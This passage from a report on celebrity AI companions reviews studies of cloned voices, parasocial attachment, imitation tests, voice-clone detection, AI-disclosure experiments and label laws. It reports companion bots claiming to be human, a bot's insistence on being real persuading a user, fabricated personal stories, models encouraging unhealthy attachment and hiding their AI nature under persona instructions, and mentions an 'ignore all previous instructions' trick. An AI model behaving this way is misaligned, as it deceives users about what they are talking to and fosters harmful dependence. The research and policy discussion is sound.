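A licence also gives the celebrity someone to complain to and permission they can withdraw. This does not always stop a bot, as Caryn Marjorie found with Forever Voices, but she could end her later arrangement with BanterAI, and that bot closed. People copied without permission have to find the copy first, then rely on a lawsuit, a journalist or an organisation powerful enough to put pressure on the company.

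Meta's image generator shows how effective that last kind of pressure can be. On 7 July 2026 the company launched Muse Image with a feature that let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into an AI picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) describes the dispute over whether people should have to opt out of such uses or companies should get their agreement first. The Hollywood talent agency CAA told Meta that its clients disapproved and called for "clear, documented consent", according to Tubefilter (2026), and SAG-AFTRA also objected. Meta dropped the feature after three days, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Riverfront Times' *Here’s Why Meta Killed the AI Feature That Stole Your Content* quotes the company's statement that it had "missed the mark".

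The critics probably won so quickly because the feature was public, affected a great many people and could be switched off. None of this was true of Vanniall's double. It existed only in a private chat, so she could not have searched for it, and Meta had no listing to delete, as it had with the Swift bots and Mr He's companion. A complaint about one conversation would not prevent the next. A company running a general assistant can prevent such copies only by making the system refuse to put recognisable people into sexual scenes, whatever the user calls them, and by testing that refusal as hard as Vanniall did. For someone like Cole, who has no likeness business or agency behind her, that refusal would be most of the protection available.

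## Experiments on familiar voices and faces: trust and attachment

Meta reportedly paid millions of dollars for film stars' voices, presumably because it expected people to respond differently to an assistant that sounds like Judi Dench. The cases cannot show whether they do, because no company has published a comparison between the famous version of a bot and the same bot with an unknown voice. Researchers have begun to make such comparisons and have found little evidence that a familiar voice alone makes people trust an artificial character more. Attachment is harder to judge, because the experiments that had people talk to bots for days or weeks used bots with no famous identity.

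### What a cloned voice could bring with it

In the most direct test so far, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of people their participants already knew and gave the voices to an animated character. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, they distinguish three effects this could have.

Suppose a gardening app has a cartoon mole that speaks in the cloned voice of Nora Vale, an invented television gardener. Identity activation happens when the voice reminds a listener of Vale and of what he knows and feels about her, so that he expects to hear about compost. Trait transfer happens when his opinion of the mole moves towards his opinion of Vale, so that he finds the mole patient because Vale seems patient. Person reconstruction happens when the voice brings back his whole impression of her, so that he judges the mole to be patient,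 generous, slightly pushy and reliable about blight, just as he judges Vale.

A company that licenses a voice to make its bot seem trustworthy needs at least trait transfer. Identity activation alone would draw attention to the bot, which may be worth paying for, but it gives users no new reason to rely on its answers.

Kuch and colleagues first asked participants to rate the real person from memory. The participants then watched the same character speak the same words in two voices, one cloned from the person they knew and the other from a stranger. The order of the voices was random. Because both voices were clones, any general dislike of synthetic speech should have affected both. For each quality, the researchers calculated a distance:

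```
distance = |rating of the real person − rating of the character|
```

For example, a student might rate her lecturer 6 out of 7 for likability, and rate the character 4 when it has the lecturer's voice and 3 when it has the stranger's. The character's rating is 2 points from the lecturer's in the first case and 3 points in the second. The smaller gap with the lecturer's voice counts as evidence of transfer.

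The vertical bars mean that the direction of the gap does not matter. A student who dislikes the lecturer might rate him 2, the character with his voice 3, and the character with the stranger's voice 5. The distances are then 1 and 3, which counts as transfer even though the familiar voice has made the character less likeable. The measure therefore shows whether ratings of a character move closer to ratings of the person whose voice it uses, but not directly whether a famous voice makes people like or trust a bot more.

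### A lecturer and two content creators

The first study took place in a university class. Seventeen students used their own phones and headphones to rate their lecturer and the character, which spoke for about 14 seconds in each voice. The second study was online. It used the voices of two social media creators and recruited participants mostly from the creators' Reddit communities. Of the 208 people who started, 65 remained after checks that included whether they knew the creator's real and stage names and had watched them in the past three months. Each clip contained about 43 seconds of trivia statements. Before this study, the researchers registered their prediction that the familiar voice would produce smaller distances.

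Three results reached the usual threshold for statistical significance:

| Familiar person | Quality rated | Average distance, stranger's voice | Average distance, familiar voice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Likability | 2.56 | 1.96 | 0.010 |
| Lecturer | Agreeableness | 1.74 | 1.28 | 0.038 |
| Content creator | Extraversion | 1.19 | 1.02 | 0.041 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the voice had no effect. The lecturer study found no significant difference in competence or the other four personality traits. The creator study found none in likability, competence, trust or the other four traits. Only the creator study measured trust, so the best direct evidence on cloned voices and trust is a single null result from 65 people.

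Even the three positive results need caution, because the researchers tested many qualities without correcting for multiple tests. At a threshold of 0.05, a test of an effect that does not exist comes out significant one time in twenty. The creator study included eight tests. If they were independent and none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The study's one significant result, for extraversion (p = 0.041), is therefore unremarkable. It is also far above 0.00625, the threshold under a common correction that divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

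The lecturer study included seven tests, so the corrected significance threshold is about 0.007, which likability narrowly misses at p = 0.010. If the tests were independent, the probability of two false positives among the seven would be about 4%. They probably weren't, since people who find someone likeable tend to find them agreeable too. A better reason to doubt the two effects is that neither reappeared in the creator study, which had almost four times as many participants.

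Kuch and colleagues suggest that the difference between the studies may be real. Students had met their lecturer and so had a fuller impression of them, whereas followers know a creator through a screen, where the voice matters more. Extraversion is also easier to hear than kindness, because it shows in loudness and energy. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

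The followers' comments suggest that the clones did achieve identity activation. Seventeen comments mentioned recognising the familiar voice, often while pointing out how it differed from the original. Five comments called the stranger's voice natural or pleasant, against one for the familiar voice. Three complained that the familiar voice did not suit the character's appearance, against one for the stranger's. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people who know a voice well can judge a copy against the original.

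Participants in both conditions complained most often about the character's stiff, artificial face. Several doubted that they could judge a personality from such a clip at all. The character only recited sentences, and participants could not talk to it. These limits applied equally to both voices, so they should not have favoured either one, but they could easily have hidden a modest effect.

A voice assistant such as Meta AI has no stiff face to distract its users. Kuch and colleagues cite earlier research on phone scams, in which flawed clones of familiar voices were still persuasive, and note that those listeners heard only audio. A celebrity voice might have a stronger effect in a phone call than in their experiment. But a long call would give the listener more time to notice mistakes.

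Despite their weak results, Kuch and colleagues advise against using familiar voices by default in social robots, and against ever using them without consent. They worry that a mismatch could unsettle people, especially in healthcare and education, where users may be vulnerable. Their advice is more cautious than their data alone would require, but it is reasonable because familiar voices have so little proven benefit to weigh against the risk.

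### Human, virtual and copied influencers

Marketing and media researchers have also asked whether audiences respond differently to real and artificial influencers. In an early experiment, reported in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, Stein, Breves and Anders (2022) showed 179 people, mostly students, a three-minute video of one of two Twitch streamers. MeghanYeah is a human who appears as herself, while CodeMiko is a realistic digital character who copies the movements of the woman who plays her. Both streamers wore witch costumes and played the same part of the same horror game.

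Parasocial interaction, the sense of a two-way exchange during the video, was almost the same for both streamers, at 3.09 out of 5 for the virtual one and 3.00 for the human. The researchers had expected the human to score higher. Their analysis suggests that two opposing effects cancelled out. Viewers saw CodeMiko as having less of a human mind and being less like themselves, and both perceptions were associated with weaker involvement. When the researchers controlled for these perceptions, viewers responded more strongly to CodeMiko, perhaps because she was a novelty. A real woman performed as CodeMiko, so the result may not apply to software that generates its own words.

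Pan (2025), in *Influencer Marketing Effectiveness*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, came closer to testing what a real identity adds to an artificial figure. In one experiment, women watched an influencer sell a handbag. Some saw a real influencer. The others all saw the same AI-generated video, but Pan told some of them that it showed a digital copy of a real influencer and the rest that the figure had no human counterpart. Any difference between these last two groups must therefore come from the description.

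| Average rating out of 5 | Real influencer | "Copy of a real influencer" | "Entirely AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 3.33 | 3.19 | 2.72 |
| Warmth | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Competence | 3.61 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Parasocial relationship | 2.35 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Wish to follow, share or recommend | 2.19 | 1.88 | 1.65 |

The supposed copy scored significantly higher than the supposedly artificial figure on every measure except the wish to follow, share or recommend. But Pan excluded 103 of the 386 women who passed an attention check, because they misidentified the kind of influencer they had seen. This left 104 women in the copy group and 75 in the wholly artificial group, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

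A second experiment, with 332 men and women and far fewer exclusions, is more reliable. Credibility was again higher for the supposed copy, but warmth, competence and the parasocial relationship no longer differed. The description also had no consistent effect on the prices people offered. They offered more for sunglasses when they thought the seller was a copy of a real person (£14.86 against £10.11), but more for headphones when they thought she was entirely artificial (£24.13 against £15.78).

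Pan's experiments suggest that people find a copy somewhat more credible when they know it is based on a real person. However, the credibility questionnaire is a loose measure of trust, because it included questions about whether the influencer was an expert, stylish and pretty. The supposed original was also not famous, so the experiments did not test the effect of copying a celebrity whom the viewer already admires, which could be larger.

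The thesis's measure of the parasocial relationship also fits the experiment badly. Participants who had watched one short clip had to say whether they missed the influencer when she did not post on time. A lasting bond takes longer to form. In a Dutch experiment reported in MediaCat's *Study*, researchers assigned 185 young women to follow either a human or a virtual influencer for a month. Both influencers had the same profile, but the virtual one's photographs had a cartoon filter and hashtags that identified her as artificial.

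The women interacted with a post or story every day and answered questions five times. Their bonds developed through similar stages whichever influencer they followed. When the researchers told the women they had seen the last post, both groups reported similar distress. This is better evidence on attachment than a single video, and it suggests that regular contact matters more than whether the figure is human. But neither influencer was someone the women already knew, and following posts is closer to watching television, as Horton and Wohl described it, than to talking to a chatbot.

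The bond may still matter commercially. Shaji, Mrad and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Parasocial Relationship Theory*, surveyed people about virtual influencers and found that those who reported stronger parasocial relationships were more inclined to buy what the influencers promoted. The survey cannot show which came first, because people who like the products may also warm to the influencer.

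### When the copy gets the person wrong

A familiar identity can also reduce trust when the copy doesn't match it. For *Social Media Clones*, researchers built GPT-4 chatbots from 100 messages written by each of six people, and asked 18 of those people's social media contacts to chat with the copies for five minutes. The contacts knew they were talking to an AI.

One participant asked an AI copy of a friend to name the worst film it had ever watched. It named *The Room*, a popular answer online, but he knew his friend had never seen it, and he trusted the copy's later answers less. Another found a copy so much friendlier than the real person that he felt "catfished", or deceived by a false identity. Several interviewees expected a copy to influence them more if they did not know the real person well.

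This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody measured how much trust fell, but the pattern makes sense. Devoted fans are likely to notice mistakes about their star's films, interviews and jokes, but they know much less about the star's private life. The mistakes they are least likely to notice are therefore often the ones that harm the celebrity most. A fan of Caryn Marjorie might have caught CarynAI misnaming one of her videos, but could not have known that its story about her parents' drug addiction was false.

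Claims of closeness can also put people off. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that American participants rated a chatbot as less likeable and less human when it made claims about its relationship with the user. They also trusted it less, both emotionally and as a reliable source. Frequent AI users generally gave higher ratings on all these measures, especially trust. People who seek out a companion may therefore be more receptive than the average participant, and a celebrity's fans may be more receptive still. Nobody seems to have compared how people respond to the same affectionate message from a star they love and from an unknown bot.

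### Attachment over days and weeks

The conversation studies below all used bots without a famous identity, so they show how much attachment can develop before a celebrity's likeness adds to it.

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 students in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal, for at least five minutes each evening. About half chatted first. The students filled in the same questionnaire after each period.

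Students rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 on average after the chats, compared with 51.6 after journaling. Trust barely differed, at 3.30 out of 5 after the chats and 3.25 after journaling. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the trust data were between five and six times as likely if chatting had no effect as if it had one, which is moderate evidence of no effect. Dependence on AI did not differ significantly either.

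This is consistent with treating trust and attachment separately, though perceived empathy is only a step towards attachment. Ho and colleagues took no baseline measurements, so they can compare the two periods but cannot tell how much either one changed the participants. For students who chatted first, some effects of the chats may also have carried over into the journaling week. Five short chats are a weak test of dependence, which developed over months in the worst reported cases.

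*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a longer experiment, a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people used a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and both the mode and the type of conversation affected emotional dependence. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end of the trial, after the researchers controlled for initial dependence. Those who saw it as a friend were slightly more dependent and socialised slightly less with people.

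The researchers did not assign trust at random, so it may have caused dependence, resulted from it, or both. The finding is compatible with that of Ho and colleagues because a week of friendly chat may leave average trust unchanged even if the people who trusted the bot most come to depend on it.

In the first week, participants in Hwang and colleagues' study rated their attachment to the plain chatbot 0.30 points lower than their attachment to their own companions on Replika or Character.AI. The gap widened to 0.79 in the second week, perhaps as the novelty wore off, then narrowed to 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth.

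Other differences in feeling remained in the fourth week. Participants still rated the relationship with their own companion 0.81 points higher on a scale that asked, among other things, whether the companion was irreplaceable, and they expected to miss it considerably more if they lost it. Only 84 of the original 110 participants completed the last week, and those who disliked the plain bot may have been more likely to quit, so the convergence may look stronger than it was.

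If a famous identity adds to attachment, it may do so by making the companion harder to replace and its loss more painful. Almost any friendly bot can ask about someone's day, but a Taylor Swift fan may feel that only a bot modelled on Swift will do. This is a guess, though, and the users in Hwang's study came to see their companions as irreplaceable without necessarily having chosen a celebrity.

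### What fans say they want

Lopez and Taylor analysed 813 Reddit comments about Character.AI and grouped the reasons fans gave for using it into five motives. Some wanted to extend a story or talk to a favourite character or performer. Others wanted relief from loneliness, or a safe place away from people who had hurt or rejected them. Some started because a friend or relative recommended the site, and some used it to prepare for conversations with real people. Others used it out of curiosity or boredom, or for fun.

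Several fans talked to bots of favourite performers who had died, and found it comforting or healing. This is the strongest argument for a licence like the one James Earl Jones signed. It also suggests that an estate should be careful, because a bereaved fan might find it hard to lose the performer again when the licence ends.

"Real people" was the most strongly associated word pair in the comments, often because fans were glad to avoid real people. A bot that convinced these fans it was the actual star might lose its appeal.

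The comments cannot show how common any of this is. Two student assistants, both fans, picked out comments in which people explained their own use, and most of the examples concern fictional characters. In a separate count of words, the language of parasocial attachment made up only 0.16% of the text, although attachment had seemed prominent when the researchers read the comments. They suspect the count missed much of it, because people describe a bond with a character in the same words as any other friendship or romance.

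### How models respond to growing attachment

A bot's replies can encourage or discourage attachment, whatever its persona. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, built a test of this by having one language model play a user who becomes steadily more attached to a second model. Their four invented users include Ray, a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk about finding something to do. In conversations of up to twelve exchanges, the simulated user might treat the chatbot as a person, express affection for it, or hand it decisions and let it replace human company. Some conversations included all three behaviours, and those in a control condition included none.

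The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with five conversations for each combination of user and condition, 800 in total. Two other models then scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for maintaining a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. A chatbot could comfort a distressed user without penalty, but it scored badly if it agreed that it could replace the user's friends.

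According to the primary judge's scores, six of the eight models encouraged the relationship significantly more when the user applied all three kinds of pressure than in the control condition. Models from the same company behaved fairly similarly, while models from different companies differed more. This suggests that a company's training choices matter more than the size of its model, so developers may be able to reduce the problem.

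The size of the effect is less certain, because the two judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons, though they agreed on the ranking of the models. The simulated users also cannot show whether a real person would have become attached, or how often real users behave like this. The models were those free to consumers in April 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

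CoMPASS tested general assistants, which are not set up for romance as celebrity companions usually are. When a bot's instructions tell it to be the user's girlfriend, the deployer, not the user, has established the relationship before the first message. The benchmark could be adapted to measure the effect of this by giving the same model a celebrity persona, an invented persona or no persona, and scoring its replies to Ray.

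### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a celebrity companion and followed them for weeks. The existing studies each have some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Person familiar to participants | Two-way conversation | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuch and colleagues | Yes | No | Under a minute per voice |
| Pan | No | No | One short video |
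| Dutch influencer experiment | No | No, daily posts | One month |
| *Social Media Clones* | Yes, a social media contact | Yes | Five minutes |
| Ho and colleagues | No | Yes | Five days |
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | No | Yes | Four weeks |

A proper trial would give each fan of a star the same language model, presented as the star, as an invented character with a similar manner, or as a plain chatbot. It would also need to include people who are not fans, to separate the effect of the star from that of a well-written persona. The researchers could test trust by seeing whether people acted on subtly wrong advice, and could measure attachment by how they felt when the bot was gone. They would ask separately whether anyone believed the star was writing the messages.

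Such a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but could matter across millions of users. Kuch and colleagues had 65 participants in their larger study, but they needed fewer because each participant heard both voices.

The trial would also be hard to run safely. Hwang and colleagues found that attachment could form within a few conversations, and they recommend that chatbots in such studies check for signs of harmful reliance, encourage people to stop and alert the researchers at once. These precautions would matter even more if fans were given a convincing copy of someone they adore and lost it after a month.

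## Whether users can tell the copy from the person, and whether AI labels help

In most of the experiments on trust and attachment, people knew they were dealing with software. To find out whether a copy can make people believe the real person is there, researchers have to let them judge for themselves. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who are you?* with a test they call the Personal Imitation Game, which adapts the Turing test. In the original, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden players and tries to work out which one is human.

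### The Personal Imitation Game

Three people who know one another play each round. The target chats as usual, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which is which. Both write in the same chat, under the names X and Y. The researchers set the topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, because otherwise the interrogator could ask what the target gave them for their last birthday.

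The researchers first ran 30 rounds with groups of students and no AI. Interrogators picked the right person in 17 rounds, hardly better than chance, so people can imitate their friends fairly well in text.

The team then built a copy of the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system looked up the 50 most relevant extracts from the archive, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a message in his style, which appeared at human typing speed. The other players were 20 friends and colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers did not tell them that an AI was playing.

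In ten rounds, interrogators had to choose between the copy and a friend pretending to be the author, and they chose the copy seven times. In another twenty, they had to choose between the copy and the author himself, and they chose the author thirteen times. These are too few rounds to show that the copy is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. If the interrogators had only been guessing, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur 34% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur 26% of the time. To reach the usual 5% threshold, one side would have had to win at least nine of the ten rounds, or fifteen of the twenty.

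The results also do not show that the copy was as good as the original. The 95% confidence interval for picking out the real author runs from 43% to 82%, so his friends may be able to identify him about four times in five, or may do slightly worse than chance. If they would really choose the copy over him in 35% of rounds, a study would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing that the copy was worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also an old model by now, and a current one might do better.

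When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 players said they had suspected an AI. The main sign was that the copy exaggerated the author's style, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also didn't argue back when an interrogator called it incompetent, whereas the author would have.

### Friends, strangers and fans

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that strangers were much easier to fool than friends. The study used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages and a small open model to build five imitations of that person. For each question, judges ranked the volunteer's real answer and the five imitations, in shuffled order, by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real answer first most often. Five strangers, who had only a short profile of the volunteer,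 ranked one of the imitations significantly higher than the real answer. The test involved only one volunteer and very few judges, but the gap between the groups was large.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, tested AI copies of 12 people on 114 judges who knew them. After a three-minute chat, the judges took the best copy for the real person 44% of the time, and recognised the real person 71% of the time. The best copy was a small model trained further on the person's own messages, and the training cost less than $5 in computing. Models given only instructions, a sample of the person's chat and a store of memories passed as the person at most 25% of the time. The persona prompts that many companions use may therefore be a fairly weak way to fool someone's friends.

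Fans can catch mistakes about the star's public life, but they have never exchanged private messages with her, so they don't know how she types when she is tired or whether she argues back. Most groups in the Personal Imitation Game relied on cues like these, especially word choice, typing habits and two personality traits. Fans can judge these cues only from the star's interviews and posts, some of which her staff may have written. A copy that overuses her catchphrases, as the copy of the author overused his, might even seem more like her to a fan than she would.

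This suggests that a good copy would fool fans more often than it fools friends, at least until the conversation turned to something the star has discussed in public. Nobody seems to have run the game with fans as interrogators, although a willing influencer who already has a copy could do it in an afternoon.

Laboratory results also don't translate directly into how many fans would believe that a star was writing to them. Interrogators in these games know that one of the two players is the real person, so they start from even odds. A fan who gets a message from a film star starts with far lower odds. Probability theory gives a simple rule for how the messages should change them:

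```
odds after reading = odds before × (how well the messages fit the star
                                    ÷ how well they fit a copy)
```

Suppose a fan thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that the star would write to her. If the copy is perfect, its messages fit the star and the copy equally well, so reading them leaves the odds at one in ten thousand. An excellent imitation removes reasons for doubt, but it does not give the fan a reason to believe she is talking to the star. That reason has to come from somewhere else, such as knowing that an influencer answers some followers, a check mark beside the name, or a bot's insistence that it is real, which apparently persuaded Thongbue Wongbandue.

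### Passing for a human being

Some companions combine a famous face with an invented character, as Billie did. A user can believe in such a companion if it seems human, even if it doesn't talk like any particular person. Language models have been good at this easier task since at least 2025.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people play 1,023 games. In each, an interrogator chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then decided which was the human. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without that persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games with the persona and 38% without, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

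Every companion has a persona, and adding one roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. The interrogators were also trying to catch the machine, which companion users seldom do. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked directly whether the other player was human in only 19%. They were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or tried tricks such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions.

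Newer tests with smaller samples had similar results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges in 36 games were right 47% of the time, wrong 44%, and undecided in the rest, although the researchers had expected the model to struggle in Finnish. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another in group chats, and people sometimes mistook a model for a human.

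These results do not show that a model can pass for a particular celebrity. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that a successful fictional persona is not a copy of anyone, and that judges in most Turing tests have no particular person in mind to compare the model with.

### Cloned voices

People are also poor at recognising cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and the original for the same speaker about 80% of the time. They identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

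Listeners who know the speaker ought to be better at telling a cloned voice from the real one. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners had never heard the speakers before, and that people usually remember a partner's or friend's voice in much more detail. The evidence is less encouraging for voices that listeners know from public life.

López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners judged 76.7% of clips correctly when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. An earlier survey of 200 people, which the paper cites, found a large gap, with about 80% correct for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. The Spanish experiment was small and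 could have missed a modest advantage for familiar voices, but it would probably have detected one of thirty points.

For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), Gohsen, Libera and colleagues cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC. Thirty listeners heard about 15 seconds of each real voice and then judged short clips. They correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones. They did not do significantly worse while watching for a sequence of numbers on a screen, so mild distraction may matter little. Gohsen and colleagues also review an experiment by Barnekow and colleagues, who cloned a professor's voice. The participants knew the professor, but only 37% of their judgments of the clone were correct.

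Recognising a voice and noticing that it is synthetic are separate abilities. Kuch and colleagues make this point by citing earlier research in which listeners easily identified the speaker but detected the cloning only slightly better than chance. This suits fraudsters as well as companies that sell famous voices.

Familiarity with a voice may still affect how people judge a clone of it. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about the same. Another 47 people, who did not know the speakers, tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. A devoted fan might therefore find a clone slightly off-putting without being able to explain why, while a casual listener finds it pleasant.

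Even a convincing voice clone need not mislead users of a licensed assistant. Someone who selects Judi Dench's voice from a menu in Meta AI knows that she is not on the line. A voice message that seems to come from an influencer is riskier, because the listener has only the sound to judge by.

### What companion bots answer when asked

Users who ask a bot whether it is human may get a false answer. In November 2026, Phillips put the question to bots on five companion services and reported the replies in *The Ticker Tape*, an article for the Foundation for Information Policy Research. Pi answered that it was an AI. On Character.AI, a bot of Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". One bot on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same service said it was not quite human. A Nomi bot said it was human, and a time traveller character on Kindroid said it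 was mostly human.

Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester, quotes only a handful of exchanges and does not describe the on-screen notices around them. These exchanges show that such answers are still easy to get, including from a bot of a famous person, but not how often bots give them. Few people would be fooled by a bot of Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, but the same answer from a bot of a living influencer would be harder to dismiss.

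For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would write or say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Participants asked directly in only 31% of the 3,152 responses. In another 18% they asked about the other party's life, such as their marital status, and in 11% they set a task such as a video call.

The researchers then gave 17 text models roles, such as a bank's service agent or an AI companion, and asked them the direct questions. The role instructions did not cover whether to admit to being an AI. The share of answers that admitted it ranged from 8% to 92% across the text models and from 10% to 57% across six speech models. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, so the same bot may give one user a true answer and another a misleading one if they phrase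 the question slightly differently.

The deployer's instructions also had a large effect on disclosure. When the researchers tested the best models again with one added sentence, "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed in almost 90% of cases when given no role, fell below 5%. Even "Always stay in character", which a companion company might add without meaning to deceive anyone, reduced disclosure. The effect of longer conversations varied with the model and the subject.

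*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) suggests that telling a model to be honest about its nature is a partial remedy. Diep asked 16 openly available models how they had acquired their expertise. With neutral instructions, they revealed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers. When given the persona of a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they did so in only 36%, and some made up medical training. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon persona, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

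A deployer can therefore get a character to disclose that it is an AI much more often by adding one specific sentence to its instructions, while keeping the character, though a third of the answers still gave no sign of it. Diep's questions were indirect, so the instruction might work better when users ask outright. A company that wanted to be sure could also run a separate check that detects such questions and replies with a fixed notice, without relying on the model.

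Indirect questions are harder to handle. A fan who asks a singer's bot whether she is married may be testing whether it is human, or may just want the singer's answer. Breaking character every time would spoil the product for people who know they are talking to a bot.

### What the label laws require

Legislators have mostly relied on notices. Under the main laws, users should know they are talking to a machine, but the rules differ on when and how often to tell them.

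| Law | When it applies | Notice | Repetition | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Any AI companion | At the start, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation | November 2025 |
| Maine | A chatbot in trade or commerce that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | Clear and conspicuous | None | September 2025 |
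| California, SB 243, adults | A companion that would mislead a reasonable person in this way | Clear and conspicuous | None | January 2026 |
| California, SB 243, known minors | Any companion | Always | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | None | August 2026 |

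The California statute, as it appears in ETO's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, sets the state's rules for minors and requires companies to report annually from July 2027 on how often they refer users to crisis services. Because the law does not define how to apply its reasonable-person test, Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) advises that companies may want to give notice that a chatbot is AI even when they expect most consumers to realise it. Users can sue under the law, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, so companies have more reason to follow that advice.

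The European Commission has published guidelines on the EU rules, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the guidelines cover avatars, voice assistants and companion devices as well as chatbots. Another firm, William Fry, calls the exception for obvious cases narrow.

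Whether that exception covers a celebrity companion may depend on the celebrity. A company could argue that nobody thinks they are chatting with Oscar Wilde, but it could hardly say the same of an influencer who is known to answer messages. California's test has a similar weakness, because it depends on what a reasonable person would think. The people most at risk of being fooled may be ill, very young or new to the technology, and that standard describes them least well.

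Most conversations are also too short to reach the three-hour reminder. CarynAI's users averaged about ten minutes a day in its first week, so under New York's rule a typical user would have seen the opening notice and never a reminder. Someone who talked for ten hours without a break would have seen three reminders. The notices these laws require don't have to mention whether the star agreed to the copy, which matters to fans. Endorsement rules cover whether the star was paid to recommend something.

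### What a label changes

An AI label could affect what people believe, how far they trust the bot, how attached they become or how much they use it. The largest study, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness*, concerns use. In a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, some were told that the influencer in an advertisement was AI. The disclosure reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, especially when the influencer looked very realistic. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt let down when a figure they had expected to be human turned out not to be.

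The effect reversed among consumers who had dealt with virtual influencers before, who engaged more with labelled realistic influencers than with less human-looking ones. People who seek out a companion are more like this experienced group, so a label will probably not drive many of them away. However, the experiment measured reactions to advertisements, not belief or attachment.

There is less evidence on trust. Diep cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which telling people beforehand that a chatbot's answers might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust in it. The best available evidence on attachment is the month-long Dutch experiment, in which hashtags marking the virtual influencer as artificial did not stop women from bonding with her.

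Nobody appears to have randomly assigned users of a celebrity companion to see an AI label or no label and then measured all these outcomes. Until someone does, it helps to consider what a label could do for three kinds of user.

Some users never understood that they were talking to software, and Wongbandue seems to have been one of them. Such users need a plainer notice than he got. "This is a computer program. Nora Vale is not writing or reading these messages" would be clearer, because it also rules out the star's involvement. The notice would need to stay on screen throughout the chat.

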